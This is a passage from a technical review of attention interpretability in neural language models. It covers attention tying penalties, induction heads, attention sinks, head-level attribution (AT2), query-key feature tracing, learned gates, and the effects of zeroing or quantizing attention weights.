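Another approach is to train models whose weights are easier to interpret. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, tried to limit mixing in the LSTM classifiers from the 2019 dispute. Their simplest change was to include each word's own vector in the hidden state at its position. Another method adds a penalty during training for the distance between each hidden state $h_t$ and the vector $e_t$ of the word at that position:

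$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - e_t\rVert^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of words, and a larger $\delta$ ties the hidden states more closely to their words. Another version also trains the network to predict masked words, so the hidden states must retain information about individual words.

The table shows how much F1 fell, in points, when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the attention weights of trained models with additive attention.

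| Dataset | F1, ordinary | Loss from shuffling | F1, with penalty | Loss from shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 |
| IMDb | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | 22.4 | 91.3 | 27.6 |

The penalty made the models depend much more on which words received the weight, and it lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points. Tutek and Šnajder explained why by running the final layer on each hidden state separately. The classifier's output before conversion to a probability is the weighted average of these separate outputs. In one SST sentence, nearly every hidden state of the ordinary model gave almost the same prediction as the whole text, so moving the weight made little difference. With the penalty, the hidden states of neutral words gave predictions that favored neither class strongly,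 and only a few words gave a confident prediction.

This is good evidence that mixing caused many of the results with shuffled and adversarial weights. It does not show that the new weights rank words correctly, since a prediction can depend on the weights without being proportional to them. Tutek and Šnajder also defined a faithful explanation as one that highlights the words a human reader would consider relevant, which is closer to plausibility. They acknowledged that their changes do not make attention a fully reliable explanation. In preliminary tests with more LSTM layers, the benefit often shrank.

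Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, added a number for each word that does not depend on context. The weighted sum becomes

$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i\, s_{x_i}\, h_i,$$

where the model learns $s_{x_i}$ for every word in its vocabulary. They tested this on five datasets with five encoders, including BERT, and classification performance stayed about the same. They then deleted the word that each ranking placed first and counted how often the predicted class changed. The table gives the averages for the simplest version of the method.

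| Ranking | Additive attention, unscaled | Additive attention, scaled | Dot-product attention, unscaled | Dot-product attention, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8.4% | 7.3% | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| Gradient with respect to the weight | 8.2% | 10.2% | 6.9% | 10.9% |
| Weight × gradient | 11.7% | 14.0% | 8.2% | 11.8% |

Scaling improved both rankings that use gradients, but the attention weights became slightly worse at identifying the most important word. This may be because, in the formula, the factor $s_{x_i}$ is part of the gradient with respect to $\alpha_i$ but not part of the weight $\alpha_i$, so a heat map of the weights alone leaves out the scaling.

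## Interventions on attention in large language models

The 2019 dispute was about whether a heat map of attention weights over a text explained a model's prediction. A large language model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and each computes new weights for every token the model generates, so there is no single heat map to evaluate. Researchers now ask the narrower questions of what information a particular head moves and whether the output depends on it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out much of the mathematics behind these questions, using small transformers that contain only attention layers.

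### Where a head attends and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues describe a head as a device for moving information between positions. If $x_i$ is the hidden state at position $i$, written as a row of numbers, the head computes

$$e_{ij} = \frac{x_i\,W_{QK}\,x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,x_j\,W_{OV}.$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$, which combines the query and key matrices, determines the attention scores $e_{ij}$ and therefore the weights $\alpha_{ij}$. The matrix $W_{OV}$, which combines the value and output matrices, determines what an attended position adds to the result. Training can change either matrix without changing the other. A heat map of attention weights shows only the effect of $W_{QK}$, so if two heads have identical maps, one can still make the attended word more likely to come next while the other makes it less likely.

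The split also causes errors that a heat map cannot show. Suppose a head in a one-layer model helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its weight on "keep" can depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at", but it copies the same information from "keep" in both cases, because $W_{OV}$ acts only on the hidden state at "keep". The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they multiplied out the matrices of trained models.

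### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-known case in which an attention pattern does reveal a mechanism. They continue sequences that have appeared before. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", an induction head helps to predict "Sally". The mechanism needs two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from "Sally" to the word before it and copies information about "Aunt" into the hidden state at "Sally".
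2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "Aunt". The query matches the key at "Sally", because that key now contains the information that "Aunt" came just before.
3. The induction head puts a large weight on "Sally", and its $W_{OV}$ copies the word, which makes "Sally" more likely as the next token.

If the current word has not appeared before, the head attends to the first token of the text and adds almost nothing.

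Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens that repeat three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with these sequences, but the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous copy of the current token. The matrices also had the properties that matching and copying require. A bug affected the original measurements of how heads feed into one another. The corrected measurements still showed the link from the previous-token head, but they also showed that two of the induction heads used a head that attends to the last several tokens.

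A large weight from an induction head is therefore evidence that the head found an earlier continuation and copied it, provided we know what the head copies as well as where it attends. Even then, the attention map is incomplete. The induction head puts its weight on "Sally" and not on the first "Aunt", although it needs the first "Aunt" to find a match. A map of the previous-token head shows only that each word attends to the one before it, not what purpose this serves. Gradients can also miss the first "Aunt", because softmax barely responds to changes in the scores once nearly all the weight is on one position.

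Elhage and colleagues concluded that attention weights are easy to interpret when heads act in isolation, but can be misread when one head's output changes the queries, keys or values of another. Their conclusion covers attention-only models. Standard transformers also have feed-forward networks between attention layers, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters.

### Attention sinks

In large language models, a token that has nothing to do with the prediction often receives most of the raw attention. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named this pattern the "attention sink" and measured how much attention the last token gave to the first, averaged over 256 texts of 4,096 tokens each. In all but the bottom two layers, the first token often received more than half of the last token's attention, though it was over 4,000 positions away.

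Removing the first token still makes the model perform much worse, because that token's score makes up a large part of the sum that softmax divides by. If the first token has a weight of 0.6, removing it and renormalising multiplies every other weight by 2.5. Someone running a removal test could easily mistake the drop in performance for evidence that the model was using information from the first token.

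The leading explanation, like the one Clark and colleagues gave for BERT's separator, is that a sink lets a head do nothing while its weights still sum to 1. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) shows that if a head puts all its weight on one position and its output must have length at most $\delta$, the value vector at that position must also have length at most $\delta$. An output of exactly zero therefore requires a value vector of zero.

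*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that some tasks require a softmax model to form an attention sink. In its task, a model must act when a trigger token appears and do nothing otherwise. Any model with a single softmax attention layer whose error approaches zero must put nearly all its attention on one fixed token at every position without a trigger. A model with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, can solve the task perfectly without a sink. The paper also shows a head in Llama 2-7B that behaves this way. Its attention patterns vary on computer code, but on Wikipedia text it puts nearly all its weight on the first position. For that head, a large weight on the first token means that the head is inactive.

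The first token suits this role because of masking. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later token can attend to the first, which can attend only to itself, so its hidden state contains no information from the rest of the text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's key and value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. It still gets high attention scores because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

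*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model would benefit from heads that do nothing. Each layer of attention mixes the hidden states of different tokens, and too much mixing would make the states hard to tell apart. Weight on a sink reduces the mixing. This complements the proof that softmax needs a sink to switch a head off.

Gates or a modified softmax reduce or remove sinks, which the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) considers strong evidence for the do-nothing explanation. The survey notes, however, that this explanation does not yet cover how large scores and small values develop together during training. Sinks often occur alongside massive activations, which are a few extremely large entries in the hidden state of the same token. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes an experiment in which sinks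 persisted when these entries were suppressed, so sinks don't seem to need them. Sinks may also do more in models that process images. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis of such models in which the sink carried global information that shaped the output. It would therefore be unsafe to delete every sink from an attention map without first checking the sinks' value vectors.

Sinks can also distort averages over heads and layers. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how average attention falls with distance in several small language models. In a version of Llama 3.2 with about 1 billion parameters, it fell by 87% between 5 and 95 tokens back. At 100 tokens back, however, it was 3.7 times its level at 5 tokens. Their sampling had put the first token of the text at that distance, and they excluded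 the measurement.

### Shifting attention towards function words

Dangal and Shakya then asked whether moving attention would change what a model does. They had proposed that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks act as relays that help a model retain context over the length of a clause. If so, more attention to these function words might improve predictions. They added a constant $\delta$ to the attention score of every function word, in all heads and layers:

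$$\alpha'_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\,(e_{ij} + B_j), \qquad B_j = \begin{cases}\delta & \text{if token } j \text{ is a function word}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They tried values of $\delta$ up to 2. At that value, the average weight on function words five tokens back rose 16% in OPT-1.3B, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and 24% in the smaller Llama model, from 0.0112 to 0.0139. The table gives the effects on performance in percentage points, where positive numbers are improvements.

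| Model | Random seeds | Effect of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | None significant; largest gain +0.33 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 2 | None significant |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | +2.82 at a distance of 15 tokens, −1.53 at 40, about zero overall |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 2 | Harmful at every $\delta$; worst −5.03 at 10 tokens |

Dangal and Shakya concluded that average attention describes a model's processing but doesn't control it, and that function words contribute through the information in their hidden states. A separate experiment gave this some support. Inserting commas at likely clause boundaries harmed GPT-2's predictions 80 tokens later less than inserting random words did (probability fell by 0.007 with commas and 0.029 with random words). But the random words were also inserted at random positions, which may explain part of the difference.

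The result is good evidence against inferring that more attention to function words would help a model because it already attends to them. It is weaker evidence that outputs don't depend on attention. Training has already adjusted the attention weights to make predictions accurate, so changing them may not help even if the model depends on them closely. A better test of dependence would measure how much the output changes, whether for better or worse.

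The experiment also had practical weaknesses. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift only at a distance of five tokens. They acknowledge that sinks might have absorbed it at 40 to 90 tokens, where they report no benefit. They don't clearly explain how they computed the changes in performance. The worst result for the larger Llama model may be noise, because it came from two seeds and a $\delta$ of 0.1, which multiplies a word's share by only 1.1 before renormalising.

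Dangal and Shakya offer a retrieval test as further evidence, but part of the result counts against their conclusion. Each model read four facts about invented names and then had to rank the right name above the other three. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and the smaller Llama model in 58.5%. They describe this as the opposite of what one would expect from attention. But by their own measurements, OPT's attention had fallen by 82% at that distance and Llama's by 90%, so the model that kept more attention also retrieved more. Within each model, accuracy did rise with distance while attention fell, but changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts.

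### The same attention in success and failure

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) compared attention in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, when it followed an instruction and when it did not. Each of the 2,500 prompts had an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and included an instruction not to use that word. When the most likely token was chosen at each step, the model obeyed in 1,876 cases and used the forbidden word in 624.

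The model attended more to the forbidden word in the instruction than to "Do not" in 89.6% of failures, but also in 92.6% of successes, so this pattern alone does not explain the failures. The first version of the paper did not report how often its proposed signs of failure occurred in successes. The corrected version added this comparison.

Failures were more common when the forbidden word was already a very likely answer, so Rana compared prompts of similar difficulty. The table covers prompts where the word had a probability of at least 0.8 without the instruction. The attention weights are averages over heads and layers at the position where the model starts its answer. The last two rows give contributions to the word's logit, the score the model converts into a probability.

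| Measure | Obeyed (465 prompts) | Failed (438 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the forbidden word in the instruction | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| Attention to "Do not" | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Attention to the question | 0.213 | 0.211 |
| Fall in the word's probability due to the instruction | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Contribution of attention in the last layer | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Contribution of the feed-forward network in the last layer | +9.7 | +12.4 |

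The average weights were almost identical whether the model obeyed or failed, but the instruction had a far larger effect when it obeyed. Some of that gap is built in, because a failure is defined as a case where the forbidden word stayed likely. The last two rows are more informative. Attention pushed against the forbidden word more strongly when the model obeyed, so similar weights can go with different effects, as the split between $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ suggests. The difference in the feed-forward networks' effect was even larger, and attention maps do not show those networks.

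Rana then ran the model on 250 prompts with the instruction, but replaced the hidden state at the answer position, in one layer at a time, with the one from a run without the instruction. In the first 18 layers, this changed almost nothing, since later layers could still read the instruction from other positions. In the last layer, the replacement raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38 in the successes, which undid much of the instruction's effect. In the failures, replacing late hidden states lowered the probability by up to 0.15. Replacing only a single layer's attention output never changed the probability by more than 0.10.

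These results show that average attention to an instruction is a poor indicator of whether this model will follow it. The weights of a few heads could still differ between success and failure, because averaging over every head in a layer would hide such differences. Rana studied only one model, on one-word answers, and did not intervene on individual heads or on the attention weights.

### Predicting the effect of removing a source

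If heads differ in what they do, an average over all of them mixes informative weights with irrelevant ones. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, treat each head's weight as a separate piece of evidence and learn how much to rely on it. Their method, AT2, scores a source $s$, which may be a token, a sentence or a passage, as

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\,\bar{\alpha}_{\ell h}(s).$$

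Here $\bar{\alpha}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the total weight that head $h$ of layer $\ell$ puts on the source, averaged over the generated tokens. The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the same for every text.

Suppose one head gives source A a weight of 0.1 and source B 0.4, and another gives A 0.6 and B 0.2. The plain average of the two heads ranks A first, 0.35 to 0.30. A weighted average with coefficients of 0.9 for the first head and 0.1 for the second ranks B first, 0.38 to 0.15.

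To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues repeatedly hid a random half of the tokens from every head and recorded how the probability of the original response changed. They chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted these changes. With 2,000 training texts and 32 removals for each, this takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new text afterward requires no removals.

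They tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with news summaries and three sets of questions about documents, and on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. For the reasoning model, the sources included sentences of the reasoning itself. One measure was the fall in the log-probability of the response $Y$ after removing the five sources with the highest scores:

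$$\log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without the top five sources}).$$

The other was the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual effects of removing random sets of sources.

AT2 consistently did better than gradients and the average over all heads, and about as well as a method that fits a new linear model to each text from many separate removals. It did well even on Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average did poorly. Coefficients from a general set of instructions worked about as well as coefficients from the task itself, so they seem to reflect differences between heads that persist across tasks. Computing the scores took less than half the time of one run of the model, while the linear-model method needed at least 32 runs.

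Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to shorten the input. On HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require two of several passages, Llama and the other models they tried answered better when given only the passages that AT2 ranked highest.

This is the clearest evidence that attention weights contain usable information about influence in language models. It supports a narrower claim than the one heat maps rely on, because the weights became reliable only after thousands of removals had shown which heads to trust. Influence here also means the effect of removing a source, which AT2 is trained to predict. Because AT2 adds up separate scores, it cannot represent two sources that matter only in combination, or two that can replace each other. Another limit, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out, is that attention reflects every likely output. If "cat" and "dog" are almost equally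 likely, the weights may point to evidence for both, even though only one appears in the response.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to images. It averages each head's weights over an image region and uses the averages to predict the effect of blocking the model's attention to that region. For a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, this gives 1,152 averages for each region and stretch of reasoning.

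### Why a head attends where it does

AT2 learns which heads to rely on without explaining what they do. Researchers at Anthropic have tried to explain this, but an early difficulty was that heads are often not the right unit of analysis. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for single attention layers in an 18-layer transformer. It broke the layers' computation into 100,000 features, each meant to capture one recognisable pattern, and a feature could draw on several heads at once. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret. Analysing two layers together also required only about half as many active features as analysing them separately. They presented these results as preliminary and said the main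 remaining problem was to explain why models attend where they do.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed it in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximate each hidden state as a sum of features, so the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$x_i\,W_{QK}\,x_j^{\top} \approx \sum_a \sum_b f_a\,W_{QK}\,g_b^{\top},$$

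where the $f_a$ are the features at the query's position and the $g_b$ those at the key's. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs were responsible for a high score. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to the effect of one feature on another, a product in which the attention weight is only one factor.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" forward responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only in the keys of selected heads (3% to 10% of the total). The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They got the same effect with fewer than half as many heads when they held the attention patterns of the other heads fixed. They suspect that when those patterns can change, heads in later layers start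 attending to "Sally" and make up for the loss. Researchers who disable one head and see no change may therefore underestimate what that head was doing.

Kamath and colleagues also asked the model for a yes or no answer to "The color of a banana is yellow?" One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and a different group did so when they did not, as with "red". Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads moved the attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with "yellow", but they found no clear sign of this.

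In this case the answer depends largely on the attention weights, specifically on which heads attend to "banana". A heat map averaged over heads could still look the same for both colours, since "banana" receives attention either way. A reader would need to know which heads the weights came from and what those heads copy.

The method explains attention scores, but a weight also depends on the scores of all the competing positions, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find which of those mattered. Some traces also end in parts of the hidden state that the features do not capture. In a multiple-choice question, they could show that heads attended to the option marked by a "correct answer" feature, but they could not fully explain how the model had computed that feature. Their labels for heads apply to the prompts they studied. A later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread,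 Anthropic's online series, introduces a tool called HeadVis, partly because heads can behave quite differently on broad data than on a narrow dataset.

Other researchers have decomposed attention scores in models that anyone can download. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) attributes the scores in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B to a few interpretable features, such as the category a word belongs to. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a complete circuit for a single prompt without training any features first. They split $W_{QK}$ into pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$, using a standard method called singular value decomposition:

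$$x_i\,W_{QK}\,x_j^{\top} = \sum_k (x_i \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_j).$$

Any earlier component that writes along one of these directions may have caused the attention, and what it writes there is called a signal. ACC++ estimates how much each signal raises the attention weight and removes the strongest ones until the weight falls below a threshold. It starts with the heads that affect the answer directly, then repeats the procedure for the heads that sent those signals.

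An earlier method, from *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025), used the attention scores before softmax and identified directions and components separately. The newer method gives much smaller circuits. The table shows average circuit sizes for sentences such as "When Ann and Tom left, Tom gave the key to", which the model should continue with "Ann".

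| Model | Components, earlier method | Components, ACC++ | Connections, earlier method | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

The circuits varied with the wording of the prompt. In GPT-2, they depended strongly on which name came first, and in Pythia on smaller changes of wording. When the task was in other languages, the models reused many components but sent different signals between them. A head can therefore give a large weight to the same name in two prompts for different reasons, and comparing heat maps would not show the difference.

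Franco and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each signal, then tested whether the description fitted texts where the signal was strong better than it fitted random texts. In GPT-2 Small, 63% of signals passed, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. The test separates meaningful signals from noise but doesn't show that a description is complete. ACC++ selects signals by their effect on attention weights, not on the output, but removing some of the selected signals often changed performance on the task, which suggests that the attention they caused mattered.

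### Learning what passes from attention to prediction

Instead of interpreting the weights of an existing model, Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, add a separate number for how much of each attended item should reach the prediction. A small network computes a gate $g_{ij}$ from the query and the item's key, and the weighted sum becomes

$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,g_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad \lambda \le g_{ij} \le 1.$$

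The minimum $\lambda$ is usually 0.05. Because Yu and Ha do not renormalise, the model can reduce one item's contribution without increasing the others'. The gates learn from the model's prediction errors, without labels for which gates should be low.

The test used HotpotQA and RoBERTa, a transformer much smaller than today's language models. For each question, the model ranked up to eight sentences by whether they supported the answer. The sentences included real evidence, distractors chosen to be hard to tell from evidence, and random sentences. The table compares the average attention in a model without gates with the average gate value in a model with gates.

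| | Supporting sentences | Hard distractors | Random distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, model without gates | 0.0129 | 0.0136 | 0.0194 |
| Gate, model with gates | 0.888 | 0.505 | 0.467 |

The model without gates gave the most attention to the random sentences but still ranked the evidence well, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.911 (a score of 1 means a supporting sentence always came first). A reader who used its attention weights to identify the evidence would have chosen the wrong sentences. The gates separated evidence from distractors much better.

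Accuracy, measured by mean reciprocal rank, rose to 0.914, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs. Yu and Ha also tested learned gates on 32 combinations of model and dataset, most of them for predicting events or links in networks. The gates improved 18 results, worsened 12 and left 2 unchanged to four decimal places. They helped most in CyGNet, a model that predicts facts from earlier ones. Adding an extra path from attention to the prediction lowered CyGNet's score on one dataset from 0.220 to 0.210, and the gates brought it back to 0.220.

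The gates belong to models trained with them, so they do not show what attention weights mean in an ordinary model. Like attention weights, they leave out the length and direction of the value vector. Yu and Ha removed items to measure harmful contributions, but they present the gate as a way to control predictions, not to explain them.

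## Setting small weights to 0 and large weights to 1 in a trained model

Most attention weights in a transformer are tiny. The number of weights grows with the square of the text's length, so skipping the small ones would save computation. Engineers have therefore set small weights to zero in trained models and measured how far accuracy falls. This also tests the assumption, made by readers of heat maps, that they can ignore the faintly coloured words. Serrano and Smith had instead erased the largest weights to see whether the corresponding inputs mattered.

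### Four operations with different results

Papers use words such as "pruning", "sparsifying" and "binarising" for several different operations. Suppose a head gives five positions the weights 0.70, 0.20, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and the values at those positions are the numbers 1, −2, 10, 0 and 5 (in a real model they would be vectors). The table shows what each operation does to the output.

| Operation | New weights | Sum of weights | Output |
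|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, 0.20, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Set weights below 0.1 to 0 | 0.70, 0.20, 0, 0, 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Set weights below 0.1 to 0 and renormalise | 0.78, 0.22, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Set the largest weight to 1 and the rest to 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Set every weight above 0.1 to 1 and the rest to 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | −1.00 |

Hard attention gives one position a weight of 1 and all others 0. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, 2021) defines that position as the one with the highest score, or the first such position if several tie. The paper also defines saturated attention, which divides the weight equally among the tied positions.

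The last operation in the table changes the total weight as well as its distribution. As many as nine weights can exceed a cut-off of 0.1, so their sum could rise from 1 to 9, and later layers would receive vectors much longer than any in training. Dividing by the number of weights kept avoids this and gives an output of −0.50. Rounding up also increases the weight on attention sinks. A head that puts 0.6 of its weight on a sink would put all of it there and pass on almost nothing.

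Hard attention is the crudest of these operations, yet its output of 1.00 is the closest to the original 0.95, because its changes happen to nearly cancel. Dropping the second position adds 0.40 to the sum, dropping the third subtracts 0.60, dropping the fifth subtracts 0.05, and raising the first weight to 1 adds 0.30. If the third value were −10, the full output would be −0.25 and hard attention would still give 1.00. An unchanged output therefore does not prove that the dropped inputs were unused. The third position had a weight of only 0.06, but its contribution of 0.60 was the second largest in the sum.

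### The size of the error

Let $\delta$ be the total weight of the dropped positions, $\bar{v}_D$ the weighted average of their values and $\bar{v}_K$ the weighted average of the values kept. The full output is

$$c = (1-\delta)\,\bar{v}_K + \delta\,\bar{v}_D.$$

After renormalising, the output is simply $\bar{v}_K$, so the error is

$$c - \bar{v}_K = \delta\,(\bar{v}_D - \bar{v}_K).$$

In the example, the dropped weight is 0.10, the dropped values average 6.5 and the kept values average 0.33. With renormalising, the error is 0.10 × (6.5 − 0.33) = 0.62, the difference between 0.95 and 0.33. Without renormalising, the error is $\delta\,\bar{v}_D$ = 0.10 × 6.5 = 0.65.

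Renormalising helps when the dropped values resemble the kept ones. It does harm when the dropped values are close to zero, because leaving them out would barely change the output, whereas rescaling inflates the remaining terms. A heat map shows $\delta$ but not the values.

If no value vector is longer than $V$, the error is at most $\delta V$ without renormalising and $2\delta V$ with it. *Training-free sparse attention based on cumulative energy filtering* (2026) uses a bound on the values to argue that keeping the dropped weight below a limit is enough for accuracy. It adds that the best limit depends on how the weights are distributed.

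This matters when choosing which weights to drop. A fixed cut-off removes every weight below a given size. Top-k selection keeps the $k$ largest weights, and top-p selection keeps the largest weights until their total reaches $p$. In the example, a cut-off of 0.1, a $k$ of 2 and a $p$ of 0.9 all keep the same two positions. But if a head spreads its weight evenly over 100 positions, each has a weight of 0.01. The cut-off then removes everything, top-2 drops 98% of the weight, and top-p keeps 90 positions. Only top-p directly limits how much weight is dropped, but the amount of computation it saves varies.

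Some systems instead use a relative cut-off, comparing each score with the highest found so far. *Training-free sparse attention based on cumulative energy filtering* points out that this highest score may still be low early in the pass, so the rule keeps some tokens that add little.

### BERT and RoBERTa with most weights at zero

In *On the Distribution, Sparsity, and Inference-time Quantization of Attention Values in Transformers*, Ji, Jain and colleagues (2021) set every attention weight below a cut-off to zero in BERT and RoBERTa models that others had trained, then measured performance without retraining. They tested the models on answering questions about a passage (SQuAD), judging the sentiment of film reviews, and predicting masked words.

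With about 80% of the attention weights set to zero, accuracy fell by 0.1% to 1.3%. In masked-word prediction, BERT kept 99.9% of its original performance with 87% of them at zero. RoBERTa's accuracy fell more on sentiment analysis than on question answering.

A cut-off of 0.001 set about 80% of the weights to zero, but these made up a much smaller share of the total weight. The question-answering version of RoBERTa takes at most 320 tokens at a time, so 80% is at most 256 weights per query, which add up to less than 0.256. The true total was probably far lower, because in some heads most of the weights were below 0.00000001. Ji and colleagues also found that in most heads, fewer than ten tokens on average received half of the weight. By the error formula, removing so little weight should rarely change the output much. Ji and colleagues describe replacing the small weights with zero and do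 not mention renormalising.

They then rounded the remaining weights. Three bits can represent eight values. With a logarithmic scale and a cut-off of 0.001, one value is zero and the other seven are spaced evenly on that scale between 0.001 and 1. Every weight becomes 0 or one of roughly 0.0016, 0.0044, 0.012, 0.032, 0.085, 0.23 and 0.61. In the five-position example, 0.70 becomes 0.61 and 0.20 becomes 0.23, and the output changes from 0.95 to 1.06.

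With this coarse rounding, RoBERTa lost 0.8% of its accuracy on question answering and BERT lost 1.5%. On sentiment analysis, RoBERTa lost only 0.7% with two bits, which allow four values, including zero.

Removing the small weights first made the logarithmic rounding much more accurate. Without a cut-off, the eight values covered the range from 0.0000000001 to 1, so each stood for weights that could differ by a factor of about 18. The cut-off reduced this factor to 2.7. With two bits, a cut-off of 0.01 worked best, and accuracy fell when it was above 0.01 or below 0.001.

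The extreme case is one bit, which Ji and colleagues call "Boolean". According to the documentation of the code released with the paper, StonyBrookNLP's *Attention Sparsity Analyzer*, every weight above the cut-off becomes 1 divided by the number of such weights, rather than 1 as the name suggests. The positions kept therefore have equal weights that sum to 1. This version gives −0.50 in the example.

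Ji and colleagues found that rounding remained effective down to three bits, or two for sentiment. This suggests that these models depend on roughly how large each surviving weight is, not only on which positions passed the cut-off. They concluded that attention plays "a very coarse role" in accuracy once a model has been trained.

### Ten positions, or one, in long texts

Language models now process far longer texts than BERT did, and they need a correspondingly smaller share of the positions. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) tested top-k selection on Llama models. For each query, the model keeps the $k$ positions with the highest scores and applies softmax only to those scores. This is equivalent to setting the other weights to 0 and rescaling the rest to sum to 1.

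On a set of standard benchmarks with about 1,000 tokens per question, the newest Llama models did as well when each query attended to only 10 positions as when it attended to all of them, and older ones needed about 15. This held regardless of model size or whether the model had been trained to follow instructions.

A second benchmark, RULER, has 13 tasks that require finding or combining information in long texts. The table shows average scores out of 100 for a version of Llama-3-8B trained on long texts.

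| Positions kept per query | 8,192 tokens | 32,768 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.6 | 68.0 | 64.8 |
| 8 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 61.3 |
| 32 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 65.9 |
| 128 | 87.2 | 85.2 | 73.6 |
| 512 | 88.6 | 84.6 | 63.6 |
| 2,048 | 89.4 | 84.5 | 64.6 |
| 8,192 | all | 84.9 | 58.5 |
| All | 90.3 | 85.0 | 75.2 |

The paper summarises these results as at least 95% of full performance with no more than 1% of the positions. At 32,768 tokens, eight positions are enough, which is well under 1%. At 131,072 tokens, the claim rests on one favourable value, $k = 128$, because the score falls to 63.6 with 512 positions and 58.5 with 8,192. Keeping more positions should usually bring the output closer to that of full attention, so either something other than the missing weight is affecting these scores or they are very noisy.

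The average also hides large differences between tasks:

| Type of task | Share of positions needed for 95% of full performance |
|---|---|
| Finding one fact hidden in irrelevant text | 0.001% |
| Tracking the values of variables | 0.11% |
| Answering questions | 0.23% |
| Harder versions of finding hidden facts | 0.27% |
| Counting words | 8.87% |

Tasks that needed more positions also had more evenly spread weights (correlation 0.85). How evenly a model's weights are spread therefore gives some indication of how many can be set to 0.

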